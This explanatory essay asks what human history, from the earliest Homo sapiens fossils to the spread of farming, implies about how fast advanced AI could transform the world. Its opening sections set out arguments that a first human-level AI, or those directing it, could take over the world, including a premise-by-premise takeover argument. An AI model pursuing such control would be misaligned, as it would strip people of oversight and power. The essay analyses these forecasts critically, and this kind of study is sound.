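# Human history as evidence about how fast a new intelligence could transform the world

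## The argument from human history and what it assumes

People who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have few precedents. One they often use is the rise of humans, the only highly intelligent species known to have appeared on Earth. The argument from human history uses that case to estimate how much a new intelligence would change the world, and how soon.

People draw opposite conclusions from human history about how fast a new intelligence could transform the world. Some argue that because the first species with human intelligence took over the planet, a new intelligence at least as capable would probably do the same. Others answer that modern humans lived for a hundred thousand years or more before anyone farmed, so intelligence alone changes little for a long time. The two sides mostly accept the same facts about the past, but disagree about which of them matter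 and what also applies to machines.

### The takeover reading

Brian Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) argued that governments have a decent chance of building the first AI with abilities as general as a person's, and assumed that whoever built it could take over the world. Commenting on the forum version of the essay, one reader objected that pioneers seldom win because somebody bigger usually overtakes them. The reader noted that the first operating system, the first search engine and the first government did not take over the world. Another commenter replied that the first hominid species (here meaning humans and their extinct relatives) to reach human-level intelligence did.

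Each of them was appealing to a reference class, which is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to predict it from how they turned out. Forecasters call this method the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which works from the details of the case at hand. The objector's class was "first products of their kind" and had many members. The class in the reply had one. Spelled out, the reply needs something like these premises:

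1. *Homo sapiens* was the first species on Earth with human-level intelligence.
2. *Homo sapiens* came to control what happens to most other large animals and to most of the land.
3. Intelligence was the main reason.
4. An AI at or above the human level would resemble early humans in whatever respect made the difference.
5. So such an AI, or the people who direct it, would probably come to control the world.

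A species that needed a million years to take over would also meet every condition in this list. A forecast of speed requires the further premise that humans were quick, and they were quick only by the standard of evolution, where even 100,000 years is short. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose debate with the economist Robin Hanson fills *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), made that comparison. He wrote that natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

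### The delay reading

*Takeoff speeds, the chimps analogy, and the Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the opposite case in discussing takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or effect. A takeoff is fast or slow depending on how long this period lasts. The post argues that humans surpass apes mainly at learning from one another, and that they became much more powerful only recently, once they had a large stock of shared knowledge to learn from.

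A commenter put dates on the claim. Language, abstract thought and the rest were in working order about 100,000 years ago, the commenter wrote, and the explosive change came about 10,000 years ago. The commenter credited it to denser populations, which farming made possible, and not to greater intelligence. The argument that people build on such dates runs roughly as follows:

1. By about 100,000 years ago humans had language, abstract thought and the other abilities that set them apart.
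2. For some 90,000 years after that they lived by hunting and gathering, and their numbers and output stayed tiny by later standards.
3. Rapid change began with farming and denser settlement, without any matching rise in individual intelligence.
4. So human-level intelligence is not enough, by itself, to transform the world quickly.
5. AI would at first lack whatever early humans lacked.
6. So AI, too, would change little for a long time.

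The commenter vouched only for the first three. The same comment also suggested that some new source of data might do for AI what farming did for people, and that developers can make changes to AI that evolution could never make to a brain. The post concluded that the human case lends only weak support to a fast takeoff, not that takeoff will be slow. The dates do not support premises 5 and 6, which need a separate defence.

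The historical premises in the two lists are also compatible. A species can go 90,000 years without taking over the planet and then do so, and the dates suggest that this is roughly what humans did.

### Four choices behind every version

Anyone who uses human history to forecast how fast AI could transform the world decides, often without saying so, when to start counting, what counts as a transformation, what caused the delay, and why that cause would or would not apply to AI.

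The gap between the arrival of humans and the start of farming can vary by a factor of twenty depending on the starting date. Hanson dates the arrival of humans to about two million years ago. Anatomically modern humans, defined by skeletons broadly like those of living people, go back roughly 300,000 years. The forum commenter started from 100,000 years ago. Farming began a little over 10,000 years ago, so the gap is almost two million years, about 290,000 years or about 90,000 years. The right figure depends on when minds became modern, and bones are a poor guide to that. AI raises the same difficulty. One could start counting from the first program that held a passable conversation or from human-level AI in the demanding sense of a system that does nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well, and the two could be decades apart.

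The assumed cause of the delay matters just as much. If low population density held early humans back, a forecaster has to ask what the equivalent of density would be for machines. If early humans lacked accumulated knowledge, a long wait looks less likely for AI, because AI trained on human writing starts with a great deal of it. This second explanation also weakens the case for a sudden leap. The forum post argues that humans gained a great deal of power as their shared knowledge grew from almost nothing, and that AI systems that have had that knowledge all along cannot get the same boost again.

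People in this debate call a leap of that kind discontinuous progress, meaning a single step worth many years of earlier progress. Continuous progress follows the earlier trend, even if that trend is steep. This distinction is separate from the one between fast and slow progress. If an AI's abilities doubled every month, on a trend that had been steepening for years, the result would be a fast takeoff without a discontinuity.

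### What "transforming the world" means

Humans' transformation of the world could be measured by population, output, land use, extinctions or control over other agents, and these do not rise together. The human population was probably only a few million when farming began and is now in the billions, so measuring by population dates the transformation to the last 10,000 years. Measuring by output, the value of what people produce, dates it later still, because the steepest rise came with industry. Land use gives no clear date, because hunter-gatherers had spread to every continent except Antarctica but cultivated almost none of the land. Extinctions suggest an earlier date, because many large animals died out in Australia and the Americas before anyone there farmed, though researchers still argue over how many of those losses hunters caused.

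Control over other agents is the hardest of the five to quantify, and it is what people usually mean when they say that humans took over the world. A commenter on Tomasik's essay replied that in many senses humans have not taken over the world, since the organisms that live in and on human bodies vastly outnumber and outweigh their hosts. The objection is fair if the measure is mass or headcount, but it does little to weaken a claim about control, because bacteria do not control whether a forest is left standing.

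Yudkowsky considered the same question in a chapter on a much older event, the appearance of the first molecule that copied itself. He asked in what sense that molecule took over the world, given that a single mountain on the early Earth would have outweighed all its copies. He answered that every living thing descends from it, so later events on Earth depended on it and hardly at all on the other molecules nearby. Someone measuring only mass would have missed its importance for a very long time.

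People who stress the delay usually measure output, or population as a proxy for it, so both sides can be right by their own measures. For example, a band of hunters that could drive off or kill any animal in its valley had a good deal of control but almost no output.

Work on "transformative AI" has not settled the matter. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compare four definitions of the term. Two compare AI's effects with those of the industrial revolution, and one of these adds the agricultural revolution. A third refers to radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power", which covers both output and control. The fourth describes only what the AI can do, not its effects on the world. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone themselves emphasize change that no motivated group could in practice reverse. They also plot world output and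 war-making capacity from 2000 BCE onward and find that both turn sharply upward with the industrial revolution. War-making capacity is probably about the best numerical measure of control that anyone will get. But the data begin thousands of years after the first farms, so they leave out the whole period that the delay reading is about.

Their example of nuclear weapons is more useful here. Nuclear weapons permanently changed relations between great powers, but few people would count them, or nuclear power, among the technologies that raise output across the whole economy. A forecaster who tracked only economic output could miss an AI with similar effects.

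### How people multiply and how software does

Humans and AI can both replicate, but they pass on different things, and this difference comes up in arguments about whether the human delay would recur. A human child inherits its parents' genes but none of their skills, so somebody has to raise it for fifteen or twenty years and teach it whatever the group knows. Even if every couple raised four children to adulthood, far more than most societies managed for long, the population would still take a generation, about 25 years, to double.

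A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Training it is slow and expensive, but developers do it only once. They can then copy the file onto more hardware, and each copy starts with everything the original learned, so it doesn't need the upbringing and teaching that a person does. The supply of computers and the cost of running each copy still limit how many copies there can be.

Participants in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate had already disagreed about how tight those limits are. Two guests discussed emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. Carl Shulman argued that once an emulation could do skilled work for less than a human's wage, a project with enough hardware could run a workforce orders of magnitude larger than the human team that built it, and have that workforce improve the software. James Miller described a more modest start. A group with $300 million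 might rent some $3 billion worth of machines for a thousand hours, and the resulting mind might still take ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. At that price, nobody would run large numbers of them. Hanson raised a different objection to Shulman's argument, which was that a lead in making emulations brings in money, but anyone else with money can also invest in making cheaper ones. Instant copying certainly removes one human delay, but how much that speeds things up depends on what each copy costs to run.

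### The 2008 exchange

The dispute took much of its present form in 2008, on a blog that Hanson and Yudkowsky then shared. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a coming leap in machine intelligence took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in detailed stories. He used as his reference class the few times growth had sharply sped up, including the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. He projected from these that growth would speed up again, with a transition of a few years at most.

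So Hanson was forecasting very fast change, but he rejected the idea of a takeover. He argued that early adopters had gained a smaller lead with each transition because people had become better at sharing information and depended on one another over wider areas. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. That November he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 10%.

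Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they measured different things. Hanson tracked population and the use of resources. Yudkowsky tracked what he called optimization, the power to hit a small target among a huge number of possibilities. An engineer does this when arranging parts into a working car, since almost any random arrangement would be scrap. By that measure, the arrival of human brains was a far bigger event than farming. Hanson answered that the two looked about the same size when measured by growth rates.

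They also disagreed about when the outside view deserves trust. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a later reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky granted that it works well for homework, where there are many similar past cases. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and when asked about earlier essays they said "one day before". Self-improving AI does not obviously belong with any set of past cases. If it is grouped with the origin of life, the forecast is a sudden local takeover; if with the invention of farming, faster growth across the whole economy; and if with old prophecies of a new world, that nothing happens. Yudkowsky called arguing over these groupings "reference class tennis". He preferred to reason about causes, even if that produced only loose conclusions such as "things should speed up here".

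Hanson did not accept that his classes were arbitrary. He had written in 2008 that which similarities matter depends on the purpose. His example was a hammer, whose colour matters to whether it would look good on a wall but not to how hard it is to carry. For predicting growth, he trusted the categories that economists had tested over decades. He put the chance that the historical pattern would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

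Yudkowsky suggested getting past the impasse by dropping the labels, listing the past events as bare facts, and seeing how much one could still infer from them about the new case. He expected farming to be rather weak evidence about self-improving AI.

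## What happened between the first modern humans and the first farming societies

The bare facts about the gap before farming start with the first modern humans, and the fossils give no clean date for them.

### The oldest fossils

The oldest remains that researchers widely place in the *Homo sapiens* lineage come from Jebel Irhoud, a site in Morocco that miners exposed in 1960. Researchers first took them for African Neanderthals about 40,000 years old, and a later attempt to date one of them directly gave about 160,000 years. New digging then turned up flints heated in ancient fires. Heating a flint releases the energy its crystals have stored from natural radiation. That energy then builds up again at a rate physicists can estimate, so the amount in a flint today shows how long ago it was last heated. Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues used this evidence in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud,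 Morocco and the pan-African origin* (2017) to put the fossils at 315,000 years, give or take 34,000, which most people round to 300,000.

Hublin and colleagues also compared the shapes of the Jebel Irhoud skulls with those of other ancient and recent people. The faces fell well within the range of people alive today, but the braincases fell outside it because they are long and low rather than round. So faces had nearly reached their present form 300,000 years ago, and later evolution mostly changed the braincase, alongside genetic changes that affect how the brain develops and how its parts connect. Because the older form changes gradually into the newer one, any sharp line between modern and earlier members of the species depends on gaps in the fossil record. Anyone who starts counting from Jebel Irhoud therefore assumes that the later change in brain shape made little difference to what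 people could think, which may be true but can't be checked from skulls.

Omo I, a fossil from the Omo Kibish formation in southern Ethiopia, has the tall skull and the chin of living people. Researchers long gave its age as about 197,000 years, but Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, found that it is older. The fossil came from below a thick bed of volcanic ash whose grains are too fine to date. The team matched the chemistry of the glass in that ash to an eruption of Shala, a volcano about 350 kilometres away, which had left larger crystals near the volcano. Argon builds up in such crystals as radioactive potassium decays, and the amount dated the eruption to 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000. Because the fossil lay below the ash, this is its minimum age, and nobody yet has a reliable maximum.

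Modern humans may never have had a single first population that could be dated. The preprint *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations that grew, shrank and mixed across Africa as the climate changed, and compared the results with real genetic differences among African hunter-gatherers. Of the four starting points tested, a population already spread over the whole continent fitted best, with a probability of 52%, against 26% for a start in the south, 21% in the north and 1% in the east. These results favour many linked populations, but a single southern or northern origin remains quite possible.

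The lineage also has much older roots. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (2026) describes fossils about 773,000 years old that combine primitive traits with some that resemble those of later *H. sapiens*. The features of the modern skeleton developed gradually, at different times over a very long period.

### Was there a revolution in behaviour?

Archaeologists also look for signs of modern minds in the objects people made, and they argue most over those with no obvious practical use. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, excavators found shell beads and geometric engravings on ochre, a mineral people used as red pigment. *Techno-Cultural Characterization of the MIS 5 (c. 105–90 Ka) Lithic Industries* dates the layers that held them to between about 78,000 and 71,000 years ago. People were already mixing ochre into pigments by about 100,000 years ago, according to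 *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language*. Many archaeologists treat such objects as indirect evidence of language, because a bead or a pattern suggests that its maker expected other people to see a meaning in it.

*Expanding the causal menu* recounts that most researchers long believed fully modern behaviour had appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. Richard Klein, a palaeoanthropologist, also thought the change was sudden, but placed it in Africa. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* summarizes his account, in which favourable mutations altered the brain between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. If Klein is right, people with more or less modern skeletons lived for some 250,000 years without fully modern minds, and a forecaster has to explain a delay of only 30,000 or 40,000 years before farming.

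McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, rejected the idea of a sudden change, arguing that it came from a bias towards Europe and neglect of the African record. Long blades, bone tools, specialized hunting, fishing, long-distance trade, pigment and decoration all appear in Africa tens of thousands of years before the supposed revolution, at sites far apart in space and time. If a single mutation had made people modern, these should have appeared together. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that Africans had assembled modern behaviour gradually and later carried it to other continents.

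They also suggested that the species itself might go back to the start of the Middle Stone Age, 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. In this period, African toolmakers shaped a block of stone so that they could strike flakes of a planned form from it. This suggestion is less secure. Neanderthals made tools by much the same technique, so such tools alone cannot show that a specifically modern mind had arrived. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, even proposes that one expanding population carried the technique to the ancestors of both Neanderthals and modern humans.

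Defenders of a late date had reasonable doubts about the early finds, because a scratched bone may be the remains of a meal and a bead can slip down a burrow into an older layer. One of them, quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, would accept art older than 50,000 years only if it came in fairly large numbers, with clear patterning, from deep and sealed layers. The evidence has since moved closer to that standard. *Characterizing the Late Pleistocene MSA Lithic Technology of Sibudu, KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa* lists engraved ochre and ostrich eggshell, kits for processing ochre, ornaments and bone tools among the unexpectedly early finds from southern Africa. People made such objects 70,000 years ago, so a mutation 50,000 years ago cannot explain them.

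In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African finds region by region and found that innovations appeared at different times in different places and lasted for different lengths of time. Long periods passed with little change, so the record does not fit gradual progress well either. The clearest case is West Africa, where Middle Stone Age toolmaking lasted long after people in eastern and southern Africa had given it up, as Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues note. Scerri and Will think that people across the continent had similar mental abilities but expressed them unevenly, depending largely on how many people there were and how well their groups were connected.

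Missing finds are hard to interpret. Stibbard-Hawkes, who studies what hunter-gatherers make and what of it would survive, quotes the archaeologist Steven Mithen's view that people who made tattoos, ice carvings and sand paintings would probably have decorated some bone or stone too. That is a fair point about a whole continent over 100,000 years, but a weak one about a single band, which might have worked mostly in skin, wood and song. People had thought of wearing beads by the date of the oldest surviving one, and may have had the idea much earlier.

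On present evidence, the basic abilities were probably in place by 100,000 years ago, so Klein's date looks too late. It is still unclear whether they were in place 300,000 years ago. The answer matters a good deal to the delay reading, which is stronger the earlier modern minds appeared.

### The way out of Africa, and the length of the gap

*Homo sapiens* left Africa several times. The earlier departures, including some about 125,000 years ago, left little or no trace in the genes of people alive today. People outside Africa descend mostly from a later dispersal. *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues, 2025) dates it to about 50,000 years ago. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4-3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) is less specific, placing it within the last 75,000 years.

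Hallett and colleagues studied what had changed before the successful dispersal out of Africa. They collected 479 dated layers from African sites and matched each to a reconstruction of the climate at that place and time. They then fitted two kinds of model, one in which people's tolerance for different climates stayed constant over 120,000 years and one in which it could change. The models that allowed change did clearly better in 91 of 100 repeats. From about 70,000 years ago, people increasingly used dense forest and desert, where they had seldom lived before, so those who left Africa later were used to coping with unfamiliar environments.

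The study does not identify a cause for the wider range, but Hallett and colleagues doubt that it was a new invention or a sudden gain in intelligence. They also warn that a wider range need not mean a larger population. This is one of the more useful parts of the record for forecasting, because it shows people becoming more capable in practice long before they farmed, with no known change in their brains.

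The first signs of domestication date to about 12,000 years ago, according to *The archaeology of climate change* (2025). The table shows how long before then each event happened, rounded to the nearest 10,000 years.

| Starting point | Years ago | Gap before farming | What the choice assumes about minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebel Irhoud fossils | about 300,000 | about 290,000 years | Minds were modern while the braincase was still long and low |
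| Omo I | at least 230,000 | at least 220,000 years | A modern mind came with a modern skull |
| Early use of pigments and ornaments | about 100,000 | about 90,000 years | Minds were modern by the time people left symbolic objects |
| Wider range of habitats in Africa | about 70,000 | about 60,000 years | Practical flexibility is the ability that counts |
| Main dispersal out of Africa | about 50,000 | about 40,000 years | Minds changed late, or the clock should start with the people who settled most of the world |

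The last row is the weakest as a claim about minds, because nobody has shown that the people who left Africa 50,000 years ago were cleverer than those who stayed. Those who stayed are also ancestors of living people. A forecaster can still use the date as the start of the worldwide expansion, but the interval before farming then measures how long people had been expanding, rather than how long intelligence took to have an effect.

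### Farming came in stages

The archaeological record shows no single moment when farming began. People at Ohalo II, a camp beside the Sea of Galilee, gathered wild wheat and barley about 23,000 years ago. Cultivation came later, when people prepared ground and sowed seed from plants that were still wild. Domestication followed, as the plants changed genetically under human management. Later still, people came to depend on crops for most of their food. The first states formed after that, in Mesopotamia and Egypt, a little over 5,000 years ago.

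Archaeologists can time domestication better than the other steps because it alters the plant. A ripe ear of wild cereal breaks apart and scatters its seed, while a domesticated ear holds together until somebody threshes it. This helps the farmer but would stop the plant from spreading its seed in the wild. Early farmers need not have planned the change. If they cut ripe stalks, they lost seed from the ears that had already broken and kept seed from the few mutants whose ears had not, so the next sowing contained more of the mutants.

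In principle this can happen very fast. Wheat and barley mostly fertilize themselves, so the ratio of tough-eared to brittle-eared plants rises by about the same factor at each harvest. Suppose one plant in a million starts with tough ears. If tough-eared plants are twice as likely as the others to supply next year's seed, they make up 99% of the field after about 27 harvests. If their advantage is only 1%, the same change takes about 1,850 harvests.

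Richer evidence from recent decades suggests that domestication was slow in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean coast to Mesopotamia. Archaeologists had earlier inferred a rapid transition under strong selection. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before domestic traits appeared, and the traits could then take thousands of years more to become fixed, meaning practically every plant in the crop had them. By the same arithmetic as before, fixation over 3,000 years implies an average advantage of about 0.6% per harvest. Farmers could easily have kept the advantage that low unintentionally, for example by cutting the grain before it was ripe, while the brittle ears were still whole, or by fetching new seed from wild stands after a bad year.

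Not everyone who began moving toward farming completed the change. *Prehistoric Plant Exploitation and Domestication* describes plants that people seem to have cultivated and later abandoned. One was little barley, part of a group of crops grown in eastern North America about 3,800 years ago. *Cereal Domestication and Evolution of Branching* reports that people domesticated cereals in different parts of the world between 10,000 and 4,000 years ago, so the end of the gap depends on the region as well as the stage. Moving the end date by 4,000 years changes a gap of 40,000 years by a tenth but has little effect on a gap of 290,000 years.

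### How farming crossed Europe

Farming also spread slowly once it existed. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005), in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe*, collected radiocarbon dates from 735 early farming sites in the Near East, Anatolia and Europe. For each of several possible places of origin, they plotted the age of every site against its distance from that place and estimated the speed of spread from the slope of a fitted straight line. They found a speed of between 0.6 and 1.3 kilometres a year, whether they measured distance directly or by routes that allowed for the Mediterranean. The line fitted well, with no overall sign that the spread sped up or slowed down. Farming took more than 3,000 years, or about a hundred generations, to reach north-west Europe.

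Two processes could produce such a front. Farming families could have moved and multiplied, or hunter-gatherers could have copied their neighbours. Pinhasi and colleagues tested the first with a formula from population biology:

*v* = √(*am*/*T*) ÷ (1 + *aT*/2)

Here *v* is the speed of the front, *a* the yearly growth rate of a farming population on new land, *m* the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and *T* the length of a generation. With growth of 3.2% a year, an average squared distance of 1,500 square kilometres and a generation of 32 years, the formula gives a speed of about 0.8 kilometres a year. The full plausible range of inputs gives 0.6 to 1.1 kilometres a year, close to the speed estimated from the sites. In this model, each generation settles a short way from its parents in no particular direction, and the front advances because only the land ahead has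 room.

A matching speed does not prove that this happened, and early genetic work did not settle the question. Using DNA from living Europeans, some researchers estimated the genetic contribution of Near Eastern farmers at about 20%, while others reanalysed some of the same data and got 50% to 65%. DNA from ancient skeletons gave a more direct test. *Ancient DNA Indicates Farmers, not Just Farming, Spread West* (Robinson, 2010) reported an early result, from a graveyard in Germany, that pointed to migration.

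The most detailed recent estimate comes from *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025), which simulated individual farmers and foragers who moved, had children, competed for food and died. Foragers could also learn farming from nearby farmers. Within realistic limits, the amount of learning barely affected how fast farming spread, which depended mainly on how far people moved each year. So we can't use the speed that Pinhasi and colleagues measured to work out how many foragers took up farming.

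Ancestry could reveal how often foragers took up farming, because every convert brought forager genes into the farming population. LaPolice and colleagues therefore compared their simulations with the ancestry of 618 people from Neolithic Europe, the period of its first farmers. The simulations matched best when fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year and very few children had one parent from each group. The estimate depends on assumed population densities, which nobody can measure directly. But early farmers had contributed more than 75% of ancestry across Neolithic Europe, and the foragers' share would have been far larger if they had taken up farming on a large scale.

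In Anatolia, hunter-gatherers took up farming themselves, so people could clearly learn to farm. But across most of Europe few hunter-gatherers did, so farming spread about as fast as farming families grew and moved.

### How many people there were

Estimates of early human numbers are rough, and they measure different things. Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues infer an ancestral population of 15,000 to 18,000, which they date to roughly 275,000 to 225,000 years ago in their best-supported models. This is an effective size, the size of an idealized, randomly mating population with the same genetic diversity. The number of people alive could have been several times larger.

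Most estimates of the world's population at the start of farming fall between one million and ten million. Researchers get them largely by multiplying the area of habitable land by the population densities of recent hunter-gatherers, who often lived in places that farmers did not want. The estimates are therefore probably too low for fertile regions. By about 2,000 years ago, when a few empires had begun to count their subjects, the world's population was probably a few hundred million.

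Locally, the change could be quick. LaPolice and colleagues assumed, from earlier work, that foragers in Europe lived at a twentieth of the density of farmers. Pinhasi and colleagues used growth rates of about 3% a year for farmers on new land. At that pace, a valley could go from the foragers' density to the farmers' in roughly a century, if growth did not slow as the land filled up.

World population grew far more slowly. If it rose from 4 million to 250 million over 10,000 years, it grew by an average of about 0.04% a year and doubled roughly every 1,700 years. With a starting population of one million or ten million, the average would still be only about 0.06% or 0.03%. Farmers filled the good land near them within a few generations, and their numbers then grew slowly. LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers have linked the move to farming with poorer nutrition and more disease.

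## Why farming came so late

There are two kinds of explanation for why farming came so late. One is that people had no good reason to start, since many of the first farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunter-gatherers before them. The other is that people would have farmed sooner, but the climate, a lack of knowledge or the limits of their own minds prevented it.

The explanations also differ on whether the cause lay in the individual mind, the population (its size, shared knowledge and social rules) or the environment.

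### Many separate beginnings

Farming began separately in several parts of the world, so ideas about its cause can be tested in a way that history seldom allows. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, date the first domesticated plants to about 11,500 years ago in Southwest Asia, 10,000 in northern Peru, 9,000 in Mexico, 8,000 in China, more than 7,000 in highland New Guinea, and 5,000 in West Africa, southern India and the eastern United States. Other researchers count between seven and twelve separate beginnings. They disagree partly over places like New Guinea and the Amazon, where plant remains survive badly.

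There is good evidence that these beginnings were independent. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) point out in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that people in each centre started with local plants and had no farming neighbours to copy. People in eastern North America grew sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and a native squash for some 4,000 years before maize arrived from Mexico.

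All eight dates fall within the Holocene, the period of warm and fairly steady climate that began about 11,700 years ago. If each beginning had been equally likely at any time in the last 100,000 years, the chance of all eight falling in the Holocene would be about one in 28 million. That overstates the case, because there were more people, and they knew more, towards the end of that span. But even if each beginning had a 50% chance of falling in the Holocene, the chance of all eight doing so would be only one in 256.

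So a good explanation has to involve something that changed at about the right time for people who had no contact with one another. It also has to allow for a gap of more than 6,000 years between the earliest and latest beginnings of farming. The table shows what each of the main explanations predicts.

| Explanation | Where the cause lay | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Minds or language changed late | Individual mind | Farming soon after the change, wherever the changed people lived |
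| Knowledge had to build up first | Population | Slow progress towards farming over tens of thousands of years, at different speeds in different places |
| Population pressure | Population | Crowding and hunger just before farming |
| Ice-age climate and low carbon dioxide | Environment | No lasting farming until the climate settled, then several beginnings |
| Stronger seasons | Environment | Storage and settled life first, then farming, mostly in very seasonal places |
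| Low returns and no property rights | Population and environment | Few beginnings, some failed attempts, and first farmers who already owned houses and stores |

### Minds and knowledge

Farming may have come late because the human mind changed late, through the mutation Richard Klein proposed for 50,000 to 40,000 years ago or through a late origin of language. The first farmers of New Guinea and those of Southwest Asia descended from groups that separated at around that time. The abilities farming requires must therefore have been present by then, or else have evolved separately in several populations and reached the necessary level at nearly the same time, which is hard to believe. A late change in the mind could have made farming possible, but no one began farming for at least another 30,000 years.

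Richerson and Boyd argue in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene* that the capacity for cumulative culture (knowledge and skill that grow over generations) evolved over the past several hundred thousand years. Such a slow change may help explain why nobody farmed 200,000 years ago, but like a faster one, it doesn't explain why farming began just after an ice age ended.

Robert Braidwood, an archaeologist who excavated early villages in the Near East, thought farming came late because people needed a long time to become familiar enough with plants to live mainly on them. This explanation has some merit. Many wild plants are low in protein or mildly poisonous, so a group that gives up much of its meat has to learn to process them and to balance its diet, for example by adding legumes. It also has to change what work it does at different times of year and who does it.

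But Braidwood's explanation fits the dates badly. As Richerson and colleagues note, people with modern abilities made hardly any progress towards farming for some 30,000 years. In the Near East they then went from ordinary hunting and gathering to settled farming villages in about 4,000 years. If ignorance had been the obstacle, then after that long delay groups on different continents would have had to overcome it separately at almost the same time.

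Foragers also knew how plants grow. Bowles and Choi quote the archaeologist Kent Flannery, who knew of no human group unaware that plants come from seeds. Lack of knowledge probably did slow the change once it had begun. People in Mexico were growing squash about 10,000 years ago but did not domesticate maize and beans until roughly 4,000 years later, and only then did they begin to depend on crops. That could explain part of the difference in timing between regions, but not their common starting point.

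### Population pressure

Another old idea is that people began farming because they had run out of room. The economist Ester Boserup argued that crowding leads people to work their land harder. In an influential 1977 book, the archaeologist Mark Cohen suggested that the world's population had grown slowly until, around the end of the ice age, wild food was no longer enough.

The trouble is that populations grow much too fast for this. Richerson and colleagues worked out how long the crowding should have taken, using the standard equation for a population that grows more slowly as its land fills up. Let *z* be the population as a share of the most the land can feed, *z*₀ its starting value, and *r* the yearly growth rate when food is plentiful. The time needed to get from *z*₀ to *z* is

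*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *z*(1 − *z*₀) ÷ *z*₀(1 − *z*) ]

A population growing 1% a year from 1% of the limit set by its food supply reaches 99% of that limit in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people would need only about 1,400 years to fill Africa, Europe and Asia at one person per square kilometre. An invention that doubles the food supply delays population pressure by another 460 years. On these figures, hunter-gatherers faced such pressure repeatedly throughout the ice age, so it cannot explain why they started to farm when they did.

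Direct evidence also counts against Cohen's claim that population growth pushed people into farming. Researchers can estimate whether a population was growing from the ages of the people in its graves, because the young make up a larger share of the dead in a growing population. Bowles and Choi report that in the Levant, the eastern edge of the Mediterranean, population was level or falling for almost eight centuries before the first farming. The declines lasted longer in Europe and North America. Some of the earliest farmers also lived in places with plenty of wild food, such as Abu Hureyra in Syria. Bowles and Choi allow that food might have been short even in a shrinking population, but population growth would not have caused that shortage.

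Population did matter once farming had begun. Farmers get more food from each hectare, so they can live more densely than foragers and eventually outnumber them. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet. It works only where people have already found a lasting way to farm.

### The climate before the Holocene

Farming was so difficult during the ice age mainly because the climate kept changing, according to Richerson and colleagues. Cold was less of a problem, since people could have moved to warmer places. Greenland ice preserves a record detailed enough to show climate swings within a decade or two, and these were much larger before the Holocene than during it. Records from the Arabian Sea, the tropical Atlantic and a lake in southern Italy show similar patterns. Off California, the sea temperature varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about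 2°C since the ice age ended.

Farmers still lose perhaps a tenth of a country's crops to the weather. Greenland's climate was less steady during the ice age than it is now. If the climate of the tropics and subtropics was less steady by the same proportion, floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Stored grain will get a family through a winter but not through several bad years in a row. Hunter-gatherers could cope with such a climate by eating many different foods and moving away when they had to, but farming makes both much harder.

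Plants also had less carbon dioxide to grow on. The air held about 190 parts per million at the height of the ice age and about 250 when the Holocene began. With less carbon dioxide, leaves need more open pores to take it in, so they lose more water, which is worse in a dry climate. In estimates from two climate models, plants and soils held 33% and 60% less carbon at the height of the ice age than in the Holocene.

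Richerson and colleagues' explanation works only if cultural change is neither too fast nor too slow. If people could have worked out farming in a few centuries, they would have done it during some calm spell in the ice age. If it normally took 50,000 years, the Holocene would have been too short. It actually took several thousand years, which fits the explanation, but they knew that before they proposed it, so the fit is not an independent test.

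The Younger Dryas, a return to cold, unstable weather between about 12,900 and 11,600 years ago, comes closer to being one. In the warm period before it, the Natufians, a people of the Levant, had settled in villages and harvested wild wheat and barley. Many of them became nomadic again when the cold returned, and their successors domesticated some of the same plants after it ended. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the cold period, so the weather seems to have had an effect of its own.

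Archaeologists have disagreed for decades about whether hardship started farming in the Near East. Some think the Natufians first planted crops during the Younger Dryas, a cold period, because stands of wild cereals were failing. If so, good weather only let farming continue. Richerson and colleagues object that about fifteen similar cold periods earlier in the ice age didn't lead to farming, and that most later origins of farming happened without one. Bowles and Choi cite a reassessment that casts doubt on early cultivation at Abu Hureyra, the best-known case. The order of events is hard to settle because radiocarbon dates are unusually imprecise for the few centuries around 11,600 years ago.

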